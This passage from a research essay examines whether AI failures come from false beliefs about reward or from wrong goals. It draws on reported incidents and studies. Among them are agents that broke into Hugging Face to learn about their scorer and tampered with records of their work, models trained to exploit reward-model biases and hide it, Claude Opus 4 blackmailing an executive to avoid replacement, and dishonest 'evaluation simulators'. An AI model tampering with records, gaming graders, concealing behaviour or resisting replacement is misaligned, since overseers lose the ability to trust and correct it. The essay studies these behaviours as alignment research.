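| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
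| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for roughly 30. The other motives don't depend on a transcript check, so some agents might have broken into Hugging Face anyway.

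Other accounts emphasize the search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and according to OpenAI's technical report, they inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. But a worked solution would mainly help an agent that can derive every flag make its pass look legitimate, so the scorer is still part of the explanation. Another early interpretation, quoted on Astral Codex Ten, was that the incident was a textbook example of an AI "pursuing task-success-based goals in unintended ways". That describes the goal well enough, but it doesn't explain why agents with the right answers kept working for days without submitting them.

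The counts are less reliable than they look. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

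They also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. So they couldn't test whether it would still attack if told that the scorer checked only the flag. Anthropic ran this kind of test on its own models by replaying their runs with edited evidence. Here, the distinction between belief and goal rests on an argument about what the agents would have done, which no experiment has confirmed.

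All these motives are inferred from the agents' written reasoning, which can mislead, as Mythos 5's did. In this case, the agents' actions provide some independent support. They took considerable risks to tamper with the records of what they had done, which makes sense if they expected something to read those records. They might instead have been hiding their actions from people, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of that in the agents' reasoning.

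### Whether the agents sacrificed anything

Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, so that others could learn about the scorer. One of them, EARLY[big], hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but agreed after other agents pressed it. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, mentioned a Twitter debate about whether such agents sacrificed anything, since many thought they were doomed. Cotra agrees that EARLY[big] believed it was poisoned and most of the recruits had little budget left. But she and her co-authors also found agents sharing discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

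The false belief makes the sacrifices hard to interpret. A poisoned agent already knew an answer that would probably have passed, but it thought it was risking almost nothing. Suppose it gave itself a 2 percent chance of passing and expected its experiment to raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It would then expect three extra passes among them, so it would volunteer if it valued another agent's pass at even 1 percent of its own. Agreeing to the experiment is therefore weak evidence of strong concern for others.

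The sharing that brought an agent no benefit is better evidence, although it may reflect habit. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but finding out whether this explained the behaviour was outside the investigators' remit. Either way, "passing by any means" may describe the goal too narrowly, since some of these agents were trying to help other agents pass.

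## Can a false belief about reward turn into a goal?

OpenAI's agents tampered with the records of their work because they expected a scorer to read them. If training had rewarded the tampering many times, this false belief might have turned into a goal, so that an agent would keep tampering even after learning that no scorer reads the records.

A false belief about reward could turn into a goal in three steps. First, an agent does something because it believes this will bring reward. Training then strengthens whatever produced the rewarded act, which can include a direct tendency to do it. Eventually that tendency becomes strong enough to produce the act without the belief. In the earlier example, agent A, which follows the sign to get the reward, would become agent C, which follows the sign for its own sake.

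The second step only works if the act earns reward. Reinforcement learning weakens acts that earn less than the alternatives, so an act based on a belief that is false during training will usually fade. A false belief can therefore turn into a goal mainly when the belief is outdated or when training happens to reward the act for another reason.

### How much of the act would survive

In a toy model, an agent's log-odds of doing an act (the natural logarithm of the odds) are *h* + *w* × *b*, where *h* is its direct tendency to do the act, *w* is how strongly reward attracts it, and *b* is the probability it gives to the act bringing reward. With *h* = −3, *w* = 5 and *b* = 0.9, the log-odds are 1.5, so the agent does the act 82 percent of the time. With *b* = 0, it does the act only 5 percent of the time.

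Now suppose training rewards the act. If training changes *h* and *w* in the direction that most increases expected reward and leaves *b* fixed, *w* rises 0.9 times as fast as *h*, so if *h* rises by 2, *w* rises by 1.8. The table compares the act after these increases with a second act whose numbers start the same but don't change.

| | Trained act | Untrained act |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82% | 82% |
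| After training | 99% | 96% |
| After training, without the belief | 27% | 5% |

Training has made the agent more attracted to reward in general, so the untrained act also becomes more common, but only while the agent believes that act earns reward. The trained act survives only partly without the belief, because once the agent does it 99 percent of the time, its attempts differ too little for training to strengthen the act much further.

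Real networks don't contain three such numbers, and real training could change the belief too. It could also push *h* back down if it included cases where the agent knew the act would bring nothing.

### The sailor who missed the sea

Psychologists proposed this route long before AI systems existed. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then stop depending on them. His examples include a man who goes to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea after becoming a wealthy banker, and a miser who learned thrift when he was poor and keeps hoarding when he no longer needs to. He was arguing against psychoanalysts and others who traced every adult motive to a few basic instincts.

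In most of Allport's cases, the need goes away but the belief doesn't. The sailor is rich, but he hasn't found out that sailing doesn't pay, and he may simply have come to enjoy it. Two other examples are closer to cases of a corrected belief. Rats trained on a long path to a goal kept using it for a time even after they had learned a shorter one. A man with an intense phobia traced it to an early fright from a locomotive, but the explanation didn't relieve his fear.

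The psychologist William McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of the idea, asking why, if practice turns means into motives, perfected skills such as walking and dressing don't become the strongest motives. Allport replied that only unfinished skills drive people, and that interests such as art and science last because nobody completes them. His reply relies on a theory of inner tension that has no obvious counterpart in a neural network. McDougall's objection still applies to networks, since training could make an act automatic without making it something the agent would pursue by other means.

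### A model that read about reward models

The best-known experiment on an implanted belief about reward is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They gave a Claude Haiku model a hidden objective and had four teams of people investigate it. The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The replication has three stages:

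- The model trains on invented documents that describe 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and mark down health advice that tells people to see a doctor.
- It then trains on pairs of answers, learning to prefer the one that exploits more of the biases. The researchers held out 5 biases and removed any training example where one of them applied, which left 46 to train on.
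- Finally, it trains to conceal what it is doing. This stage uses a supposed bias against answers that admit to flaws in training, which appears to be the 52nd.

Marks and colleagues had used a different second stage, which combined imitation of chosen answers with reinforcement learning.

The researchers then tested the model on five of the trained biases and all five held-out ones, using 100 prompts per bias. The prompts made exploitation easy to notice. For example, one asked for a classic French onion soup recipe, where chocolate would be out of place. Training on pairs increased exploitation of both groups of biases, and it stayed high after the concealment training.

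The model's behavior on the held-out biases shows that it was using its belief. Training never rewarded the model for exploiting those biases, so it couldn't have strengthened that behavior directly. The held-out and trained behaviors have in common that the documents describe them all as things reward models rate highly. The belief was false about the world, but the second stage made it true for the 46 trained biases by rewarding the model for exploiting them.

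This result depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out biases less than it had after training on the documents alone. They suspect that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias applied but the answer didn't exploit it, and that imitating these answers taught the model not to exploit those biases. Training on pairs would avoid this problem if neither answer in a pair exploited the bias.

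Another possible explanation for the held-out result is that the model learned to do the odd things on a list, with reward playing no part. To check this, the researchers showed the model news articles, one of which revealed a new preference and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. A model that pursues reward should follow the preference more often when it is attributed to reward models. In the original Haiku model, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In Llama it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. So Llama clearly uses what it read, but the evidence that it does so for the sake of reward is weaker.

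The 46 trained biases are harder to interpret because the model may exploit them due to its belief, a tendency that training created, or both. To find out, researchers could train the finished model on new documents in which reward models have no such preferences. If the belief were the only cause, the model would stop exploiting all the biases. If it stopped exploiting only the held-out ones, training would have made its exploitation of the trained ones independent of the belief.

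Sheshadri and colleagues did not try this, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The closest later experiments give other models new beliefs about reward.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the same model on invented documents. The first copy reads that the grader (whatever scores the model's work) rewards a certain way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the ordinary way. The second copy reads that the grader rewards the ordinary way and the other authority prefers the first. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies write loops in the first way. If the first copy did so 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent, the gap would be 80 points. A model that liked that style for its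 own sake would have a gap of zero.

The researchers applied this to successive versions of a model from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat for reward raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points. This suggests that training mainly strengthened the model's pursuit of whatever it believed the grader wanted, which is *w* in the toy model.

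But coding style is a poor test of whether trained acts become independent, because the style choices were neutral, more like the held-out biases than the trained ones. A closer test is one of honesty, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Reinforcement learning had presumably strengthened the model's tendency to finish tasks. If that tendency had become fully independent of the belief, the late version of the model would have broken its promise whichever belief it held. Instead, its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, far more than the early version's did. The tendency could still have become partly independent while the gap between the two beliefs grew, since the model may also break more promises under both.

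These results don't show whether pleasing the grader is a means or an end. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a later post by members of the same team, suggests that current models probably want to please the grader without any further motive, but adds that the results fit equally well with a model that pleases the grader now to achieve something later. The post proposes testing this by changing the model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goal. If the model pleases them only to achieve that goal, it should stop when it believes they have no such power.

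The team's full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), notes that the same procedure could be used to study other dispositions. The procedure might therefore show whether a model keeps performing an act that training rewarded after it stops believing the act is rewarded.

### When a means becomes an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this kind of change can do. It studies an agent whose reward function gives some reward for a step towards the goal as well as for the goal itself.

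Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it gets no reward. At each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, the means, where it gets a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the prize, where it gets a reward of *M* and then returns to the common state.

With *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy is always to move on. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step.

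Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 5 for each step at the means instead of subtracting 1. By this faulty measure, an agent that keeps moving earns 105 per round, or 1.03 per step, while an agent that stays at the means earns 5 per step. So the agent stays there forever and actually loses 1 per step, the worst possible result. Any mistaken reward above 0.99 would have the same effect, and 0.99 is less than 1 percent of the prize.

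Marklund and colleagues define the general mistake using the value of a state, which is how much more than the long-run average the best policy can expect to earn from there on. In this example, the means is worth about 97 more than the common state, because the prize is one step away. A faulty reward function confuses reward with value to degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

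(1 − β) × reward + β × value.

With the numbers above, a β of just over 2 percent makes the agent stay at the means. The paper proves that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, has the same effect if the prize is large enough and hard enough to reach.

The result depends on the agent being unable to collect the prize often but able to repeat the means easily. With *M* = 20 and ε = 1/15, a round takes only 17 steps, and the mistaken reward would have to exceed 1.25 to do harm, so a reward of 1, again a twentieth of the prize, would do none.

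A person's false beliefs can end up in an AI system's goal. Alice may pick vegetables over ice cream because she believes they are good for her, even if she dislikes the taste. A common method for learning a reward function from human choices treats each choice as evidence of immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this method learns value instead of reward if people compare single steps by what they expect to follow. An agent that optimises the learned function then pursues as an end what the person chose as a means. This does damage even when the person's beliefs are true. If they are false, correcting the agent's own beliefs later would not remove the error from its goal.

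Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes one remedy: model people's choices as depending on both reward and value, and learn the two separately. But Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in their example a small remaining error is enough to cause the problem.

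Their theorem is about reward functions. It would apply to an agent whose false belief had become a goal only if the agent weighed the act the way it weighs reward, as Allport's miser does with money. An agent that merely repeated the act out of habit might give it up as soon as it had a better option.

### Whether there was ever a separate belief

The opposing view is that a false belief doesn't have to turn into a goal, because a trained network may never have had separate beliefs and goals. Training that rewards running to the right only needs to strengthen that behaviour. The CoinRun agent need not have first expected a reward and run right for that reason. If it did not, calling its early behaviour "belief" and its later behaviour "goal" would describe a change that never happened inside the network.

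An experiment with implanted beliefs gives this view some indirect support. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then endorsed this claim when questioned directly and under adversarial debate. Jose and Stastny next trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and it learned to pass them by cheating.

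Models that learn to cheat in this way often begin to misbehave elsewhere, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid being monitored. This misbehaviour spread further in models trained on the documents, with average misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never read them. One would expect it not to spread if the document-trained models cheated because they thought cheating was acceptable. In models without the documents, a prompt during training saying that cheating was acceptable did prevent the spread.

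So the model's expressed belief did not determine what training strengthened. Jose and Stastny explain this by an older association between cheating and bad conduct, which the documents failed to override. In a second experiment, they implanted a new association between cheating and reasoning about ethics in terms of consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it reasoned that way more. An implanted belief can therefore shape later training, at least when it doesn't compete with an established one. They tested one model in one training environment, and the first belief was about whether cheating is acceptable, not whether it earns reward.

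How a model learns a behaviour also affects what it can report about that behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 14 hidden behaviours into models using either documents that described the behaviour or examples of it. The document-trained models confessed more readily, even after being trained not to. This is consistent with those models knowing about the behaviour while the others merely tended to do it, though the documents also gave them wording they could use to confess.

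The held-out biases are the best evidence that belief and goal can be separate. If a network stored only a separate tendency for each act, rewarding 46 acts would not make it do five others it had only read about. However, the researchers taught this model the belief and the acts in different stages, so the result shows what a network can do, not what ordinary training produces. The o3 results are more informative about ordinary training, because the reinforcement learning came first and the model could then use beliefs it acquired later.

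To decide between the views, researchers could contradict the belief at several points during training and watch both trained and untrained acts.

| View | Contradicting the belief early in training | Contradicting it late | Untrained acts that the belief favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief stays in control | stops the trained act | stops the trained act | appear, and stop when the belief does |
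| The act becomes independent | stops the trained act | leaves much of it in place | appear, and stop when the belief does |
| Belief and goal were never separate | has no specific effect | has no specific effect | do not appear |

The untrained acts would also help check whether the new documents had worked. Jose and Stastny's model shows that asking it what it believes isn't enough. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* reports that models could correctly answer questions about an implanted fact but did not recall it while working on a task. If the untrained acts stopped, the model would probably have given up the old belief in practice too. Another copy of the model, trained on unrelated documents, would show whether extra training alone had weakened the acts.

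If the model kept performing the trained acts after all that, the researchers would know that the acts no longer depended on the belief. They would still have to test whether the model was using those acts to pursue an outcome or only repeating them, for instance by making the supposed outcome worthless.

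## Which tests can tell the two apart?

A devaluation test makes the supposed outcome worthless and checks whether the behaviour continues. An information test supplies the missing evidence and checks whether the behaviour changes.

The logic comes from research on animals. *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1990) proposed two criteria that an action must meet before we can explain it by a belief and a desire. The belief criterion is that the action depends on whether it brings about the outcome, and the desire criterion is that it depends on whether the animal currently wants the outcome. A rat that presses a lever for food meets the belief criterion if it stops pressing once the food arrives whether or not it presses, and the desire criterion if it stops once that food has made it ill.

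### Three agents, two tests

Agents C, D and E all follow the sign even though the reward has moved to the lever. C values following the sign for its own sake, D wants the reward but is certain the sign marks it, and E wants the reward but has never seen evidence about the lever.

In the information test, each agent sees the 20:1 evidence that made agent A switch. E starts with the same beliefs and values as A, so it switches too. C and D do not switch.

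Suppose the reward in the devaluation test is a token that the agent can spend in a shop, and the experimenter closes the shop. D and E now value both actions at zero, so we can't predict which they will choose. The experimenter therefore also offers something worth 0.1 for walking away. D and E take the offer, but C keeps following the sign because it values doing so at 1.

| Agent | When the missing evidence arrives | When the reward becomes worthless |
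|---|---|---|
| C | keeps following the sign | keeps following the sign |
| D | keeps following the sign | stops |
| E | switches to the lever | stops |

The information test alone can't separate C from D, and the devaluation test alone can't separate D from E. Even together, the tests miss some differences. Agent B, which overvalues a reward at the sign, gets the same results as A, which has a false belief. A twin of D is more of a problem, because evidence corrects B anyway. The twin thinks the reward has probably moved but cares only about what happens if it hasn't, so it gets the same results as D. A developer who managed to change D's belief would fix D, but the same change wouldn't fix the twin.

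In a devaluation test, experimenters make the food unpleasant away from the lever, then let the rat press without giving it any food. If pressing still produced the food, even a rat that pressed out of habit could learn to stop. For the same reason, a devaluation test on an AI system has to come before any further training with the worthless reward.

A system that carries on after devaluation isn't necessarily like C, because the experimenter may have devalued the wrong thing. An agent that follows the sign because the path is well lit would also keep following it after the shop closed, and would stop only when the lights went out. The experimenter therefore has to devalue each plausible outcome in turn.

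### What the tests assume

Both tests assume that the agent takes in what the experimenter tells it. The CoinRun network cannot do this. A language model can read a prompt, but the prompt can change its behavior without changing its beliefs.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives examples of both effects. After the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, and they interpret this as a genuine change of belief. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, cast Gemini as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and Gemini replied with stage directions about its own posture. Models almost always dropped such characters when told to stop roleplaying.

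If an experimenter writes that the reward has moved and the model goes to the lever, the model may now believe the reward has moved, may be acting out a story in which it has, or may be following what it takes to be an instruction. The operator's note that stopped Opus 4.7 was an accidental information test, but it could have worked as an order or by correcting the model's belief about permission.

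The agent must also not suspect that it is being tested. Suppose the experimenter tells E that the reward has moved. E is sure it would get this message if the reward had moved, but thinks testers would also send it one time in five if the reward hadn't. The likelihood ratio is only 5:1, which raises E's score for the lever from 0.1 to 0.5. That is still below the 0.9 it gives the sign, so E keeps following the sign and looks like C or D. E would switch only if it thought the rate of false messages was below one in nine.

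Suspicion can also make the devaluation test unreliable. If D assigns a 20 percent chance to the shop still being open, it expects 0.2 from following the sign. That is more than the 0.1 for walking away, so D follows the sign and looks like C.

Capable models do find test scenarios suspicious. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, researchers asked several Google models whether they would expect to see various prompts in real use. All except Gemma, a smaller model, rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real developers. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often said it was an AI safety researcher. The researchers caution that the question itself may have made the model suspicious, so these ratings don't show whether it would be suspicious without being asked.

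### Changing a belief from inside

An experimenter can try to avoid these problems by changing the belief without telling the model anything. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write type hints more often during evaluation than in real use. Type hints are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The researchers then added a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity to suppress its belief that it was being evaluated. The model went back to coding as it did in real use, even when its prompt contained a cue it had learned to treat as a sure sign of evaluation.

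The researchers derived the pattern from the model before this training, when it had not yet learned to connect tests with type hints. The pattern therefore probably affected the coding style through the belief rather than directly. The researchers changed the belief and saw the behaviour change as a result, which is causal evidence, unlike a comparison of runs in which a model happened to believe different things. But they had built the connection between belief and behaviour themselves, and a naturally trained model may not have such a clear one.

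*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation involving a more serious behaviour. Models handled email at a fictional company and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent of those where it said it was in a test. The belief may have controlled the behaviour. But the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, and a model already inclined to behave well might be more likely to say that the scenario looked staged. Mythos 5 revised its stated estimate of harm to suit what it was doing, so actions can influence stated beliefs.

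### Reading a belief and comparing it with the action

If researchers could read a system's beliefs directly, they could check whether its mistakes make sense given those beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model saw a complete text map of a grid with walls and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

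The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts what is in each square from the model's internal activity. It was right about 70 percent of the time. It often put the agent and the goal on the wrong squares, but on average within two steps of the right ones. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the model's moves.

On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the decoded one. The share ranged from 88.4 percent in grids with few walls to 37.4 percent in mazes. If the goal is directly above the agent but the decoded map puts it up and to the right, a move to the right is a mistake about where the goal is, and is no sign that the agent doesn't want to reach it.

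There are two reasons to be cautious about this figure. First, it needs a baseline, because some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Second, the true map predicted the model's moves better overall, at about 87 percent compared with 82.5 percent for the decoded map, and we would expect the reverse if the model acted on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that they lost information by choosing a single square each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true map did, but every extra candidate also gives more moves a chance to count as right.

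The result is also correlational. To check for a causal link, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a run where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they did it in all layers at once, and only at the part of the text that held the map or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at positions like those where the probe read the map had no effect. The probe may have found a record of the map that the model doesn't use to choose its moves.

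Another of their experiments comes close to a devaluation test. In some grids, the model needed a key to open a door that blocked its way, and it picked up the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it picked up the key in only 17 percent of runs, so it mostly treated the key as a means to get through the door. But it was still somewhat drawn to the key, and 75 percent of its wrong moves in these grids took it towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time.

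The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. That association could act as an outdated belief that the key will be useful, or as an attraction to keys for their own sake. Telling the model that the key does nothing would help distinguish these explanations. The two-path result is weaker evidence than the 17 percent result because picking up the key there takes no extra steps, so even a slight attraction could determine which path the model takes.

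### Choosing between finished records

A false belief can make an agent choose badly because the agent is wrong about what will happen. The belief can distort the choice less if the agent instead compares records of what did happen. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses this idea to learn a person's goals from choices between short sequences of events.

They assume that the person scores each sequence as

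reward along the way + expected value of the final situation.

The goal determines the reward along the way, but the expected value also depends on what the person believes will happen next. For example, someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right might prefer to see it move left, because they falsely believe it can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. A method that ignores this belief may lead us to conclude that the person likes the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's method learns the reward and the expected value separately, so it can attribute the preference to a high expected value at the left edge.

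If both sequences end in the same situation, the expected values cancel, and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. A useful test for the agents above could therefore be to show them two records that end in the same room. In the first, the agent follows the sign and gets nothing. In the second, it pulls the lever and gets the reward. C would choose the first record. E would choose the second, and so would D, provided it is willing to compare a record it believes is impossible.

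The same method could tell A from B, which the other two tests can't. If one record shows a reward at the sign and the other shows an equal reward at the lever, A has no preference, while B strongly prefers the first record.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that their approach recovers the right goal if a reward function can express what the person wants and the person's choices between short sequences match how they would rank the complete futures they imagine. The theorem also requires that, in those imagined futures, what happens in a short sequence doesn't affect how often each situation occurs in the long run.

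The experiment simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One of them falsely believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same goal from both sets of choices, and needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expected values had more weight in the choices, and faster when the sequences had the same ending.

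The simulated people chose by exactly the formula the method assumes. A real person might instead judge each step by how far it falls short of the step they think is best. If such a person has false beliefs, none of the three methods that Marklund and Van Roy compare is guaranteed to recover the goal. The experiment also involved no AI system with a goal of its own. A language model would have to state its choice in words, and it might act differently in the situation itself.

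### Why asking the system isn't decisive

It would be simpler to ask a system where it thinks the reward is, but its developers would have to train it to answer honestly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study whether feedback on a system's answers can train it to be honest. They call an answer honest if it gives what the system considers most probable, and truthful if it is correct.

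An agent with a false belief is honest when it gives a wrong answer. If it believes the sign still marks the reward and says so, feedback that rewards correct answers will penalize it. The agent can score better by correcting its belief or by learning to say what the evaluator thinks. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that learns to say what the evaluator thinks an evaluation simulator.

In one example, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right during training. An agent that reports its own best judgement and an agent that predicts the engineer's label can give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only later, when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The first agent reports the fault, while the second says the code is fine, even if it has detected the fault.

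The impossibility theorem generalises this. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and the training method doesn't favour any one of the agents that perform optimally in training, then the method may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

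In their main theorem, Friedl and colleagues prove only that training may produce a dishonest agent. The theorem applies when training doesn't favour honest agents, and it might not apply to a method that used the agent's internal activity as feedback. They suggest research on such feedback but offer no solution. They also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and they consider only questions about the values of those variables, not about what the agent wants.

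In an information test, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model believes what it was told. A model might say that the reward is at the lever because an evaluator would approve of that answer, but still act as if the reward were at the sign.

### Models that act against their stated beliefs

A model's stated beliefs may have little influence on its actions, even when it isn't trying to please an evaluator. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three models that work with images and text. In one task, the agent looks for a red cylinder hidden under one of four cups. It lifts two cups without finding the cylinder, writes that cups 2 and 4 are still possible, and then answers "cup 4". It could have lifted another cup, and its instructions were to answer only once the evidence settled the matter.

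The researchers looked at turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model had just listed several possible answers. Before training, the models committed to an answer on 3 to 68 percent of these turns, depending on the model and the benchmark. The researchers then trained them using a simulator that computed exactly which answers the evidence still allowed. They rewarded the models for continuing while several answers remained and for answering once the evidence was sufficient. After this training, the models committed to an answer on 0.1 to 2.2 percent of such turns.

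Their stated beliefs did not become consistently more accurate. The reward depended on the action and took no account of the stated belief, so the improvement came mostly from acting in line with it. In another version of the training, the researchers rewarded one of the models only for stating accurate beliefs. Its success rate on games like those it had trained on was 24.6 percent, almost the same as the untrained model's 24.5 percent, and it did worse on both of the other benchmarks. (They also had to switch off a filter that relied on the model's actions, so the two versions differ in more than the reward.)

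These models show a fault that is hard to classify as either a false belief or a wrong goal. Perhaps they correctly believed that they lacked evidence but had a goal of finishing quickly, in which case the fault was in their goals. Perhaps the list of cups was only text, and a different internal state determined the action. If a belief is whatever plays the right part in choosing actions, then the list wasn't the model's belief on those turns. Or perhaps the models had the right belief and the right goal but combined them badly. Training that rewards better actions could fix any of these faults, so its success doesn't show which one was present.

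This makes both tests harder to interpret. An agent like E might take in the message, write that the reward is at the lever, and follow the sign anyway, which would make it look like C or D. In a devaluation test, it might agree that the shop has closed but keep collecting tokens.

An experimenter can check for this by giving the agent a new task where the same fact matters, such as directing a second agent to the reward. If it sends the second agent to the lever but still follows the sign itself, it has learned the fact and can use it, so something else is keeping it at the sign. If it sends the second agent to the sign, the message probably didn't change its belief. For devaluation, the experimenter could offer tokens for an unfamiliar chore and see whether the agent still works for them.

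### How far behaviour can narrow the possibilities

Both tests add to the record of a system's behaviour, but even a long record may not show what the system believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The system has learned exactly how each treatment affects patients' health and blood pressure in its training environment. Its developers now want to use it for patients taking another drug that keeps their blood pressure at a fixed level.

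Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world, A and B, that the system might have learned. Both match everything it has observed, and no one can tell from its past behaviour which one it has learned. In model A, the first treatment makes 20 percent of the new patients healthy and the second makes 80 percent healthy, so a system that wants patients to be healthy would choose the second. In model B, the first treatment makes 80 percent healthy and the second 40 percent, so a system with the same goal would choose the first.

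In other cases, past behaviour does rule out some decisions. Bellot and colleagues derive bounds on how much the system could prefer one decision to another in a new environment. If one option is better than another under every world model that fits the observations, an observer knows that the system won't choose the worse one. Observing the system in more environments can tighten the bounds, which is a good reason to run information and devaluation tests in several settings. But if the system learns that its environment has changed without learning how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

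These bounds assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve. If its real goal could be anything, the observer can't infer from its behaviour what it will decide in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues consider a partial assumption, that when the medical measure shows a patient to be healthy, the system's own standard agrees at least 90 percent of the time. The bounds are then a little narrower than with no assumption, but they still don't rule out either treatment.

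Observers can often fill this gap for animals by assuming a goal such as food, but a language model's goal is as uncertain as its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares saying that a model wants to reduce its training loss (the error that training minimises) to saying that an animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Neither the model nor the animal has to think about these objectives.

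Even actions are less informative in an ordinary conversation, because the model can act only by saying things. If a person claims that a safe is empty and then breaks into it, the break-in shows that they didn't believe the claim. But when a chatbot contradicts itself, an observer has no obvious reason to treat one statement rather than the other as its real belief. Models that use tools and work on longer tasks take more actions that can be compared with their words, though those actions also have more possible explanations.

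## Do false beliefs fade as AI systems grow more capable, while wrong goals stay?

As AI systems grow more capable, they mostly lose false beliefs that make them fail at what they are trying to do, as long as they can detect the failure. Other false beliefs can survive large gains in capability, and some goals improve as the system learns more. Many researchers expect a simpler pattern, in which false beliefs fade and wrong goals stay. If so, a developer who finds a false belief can hope that the next model won't have it, while a wrong goal will do more damage in a more capable system.

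### Why reality corrects beliefs but not goals

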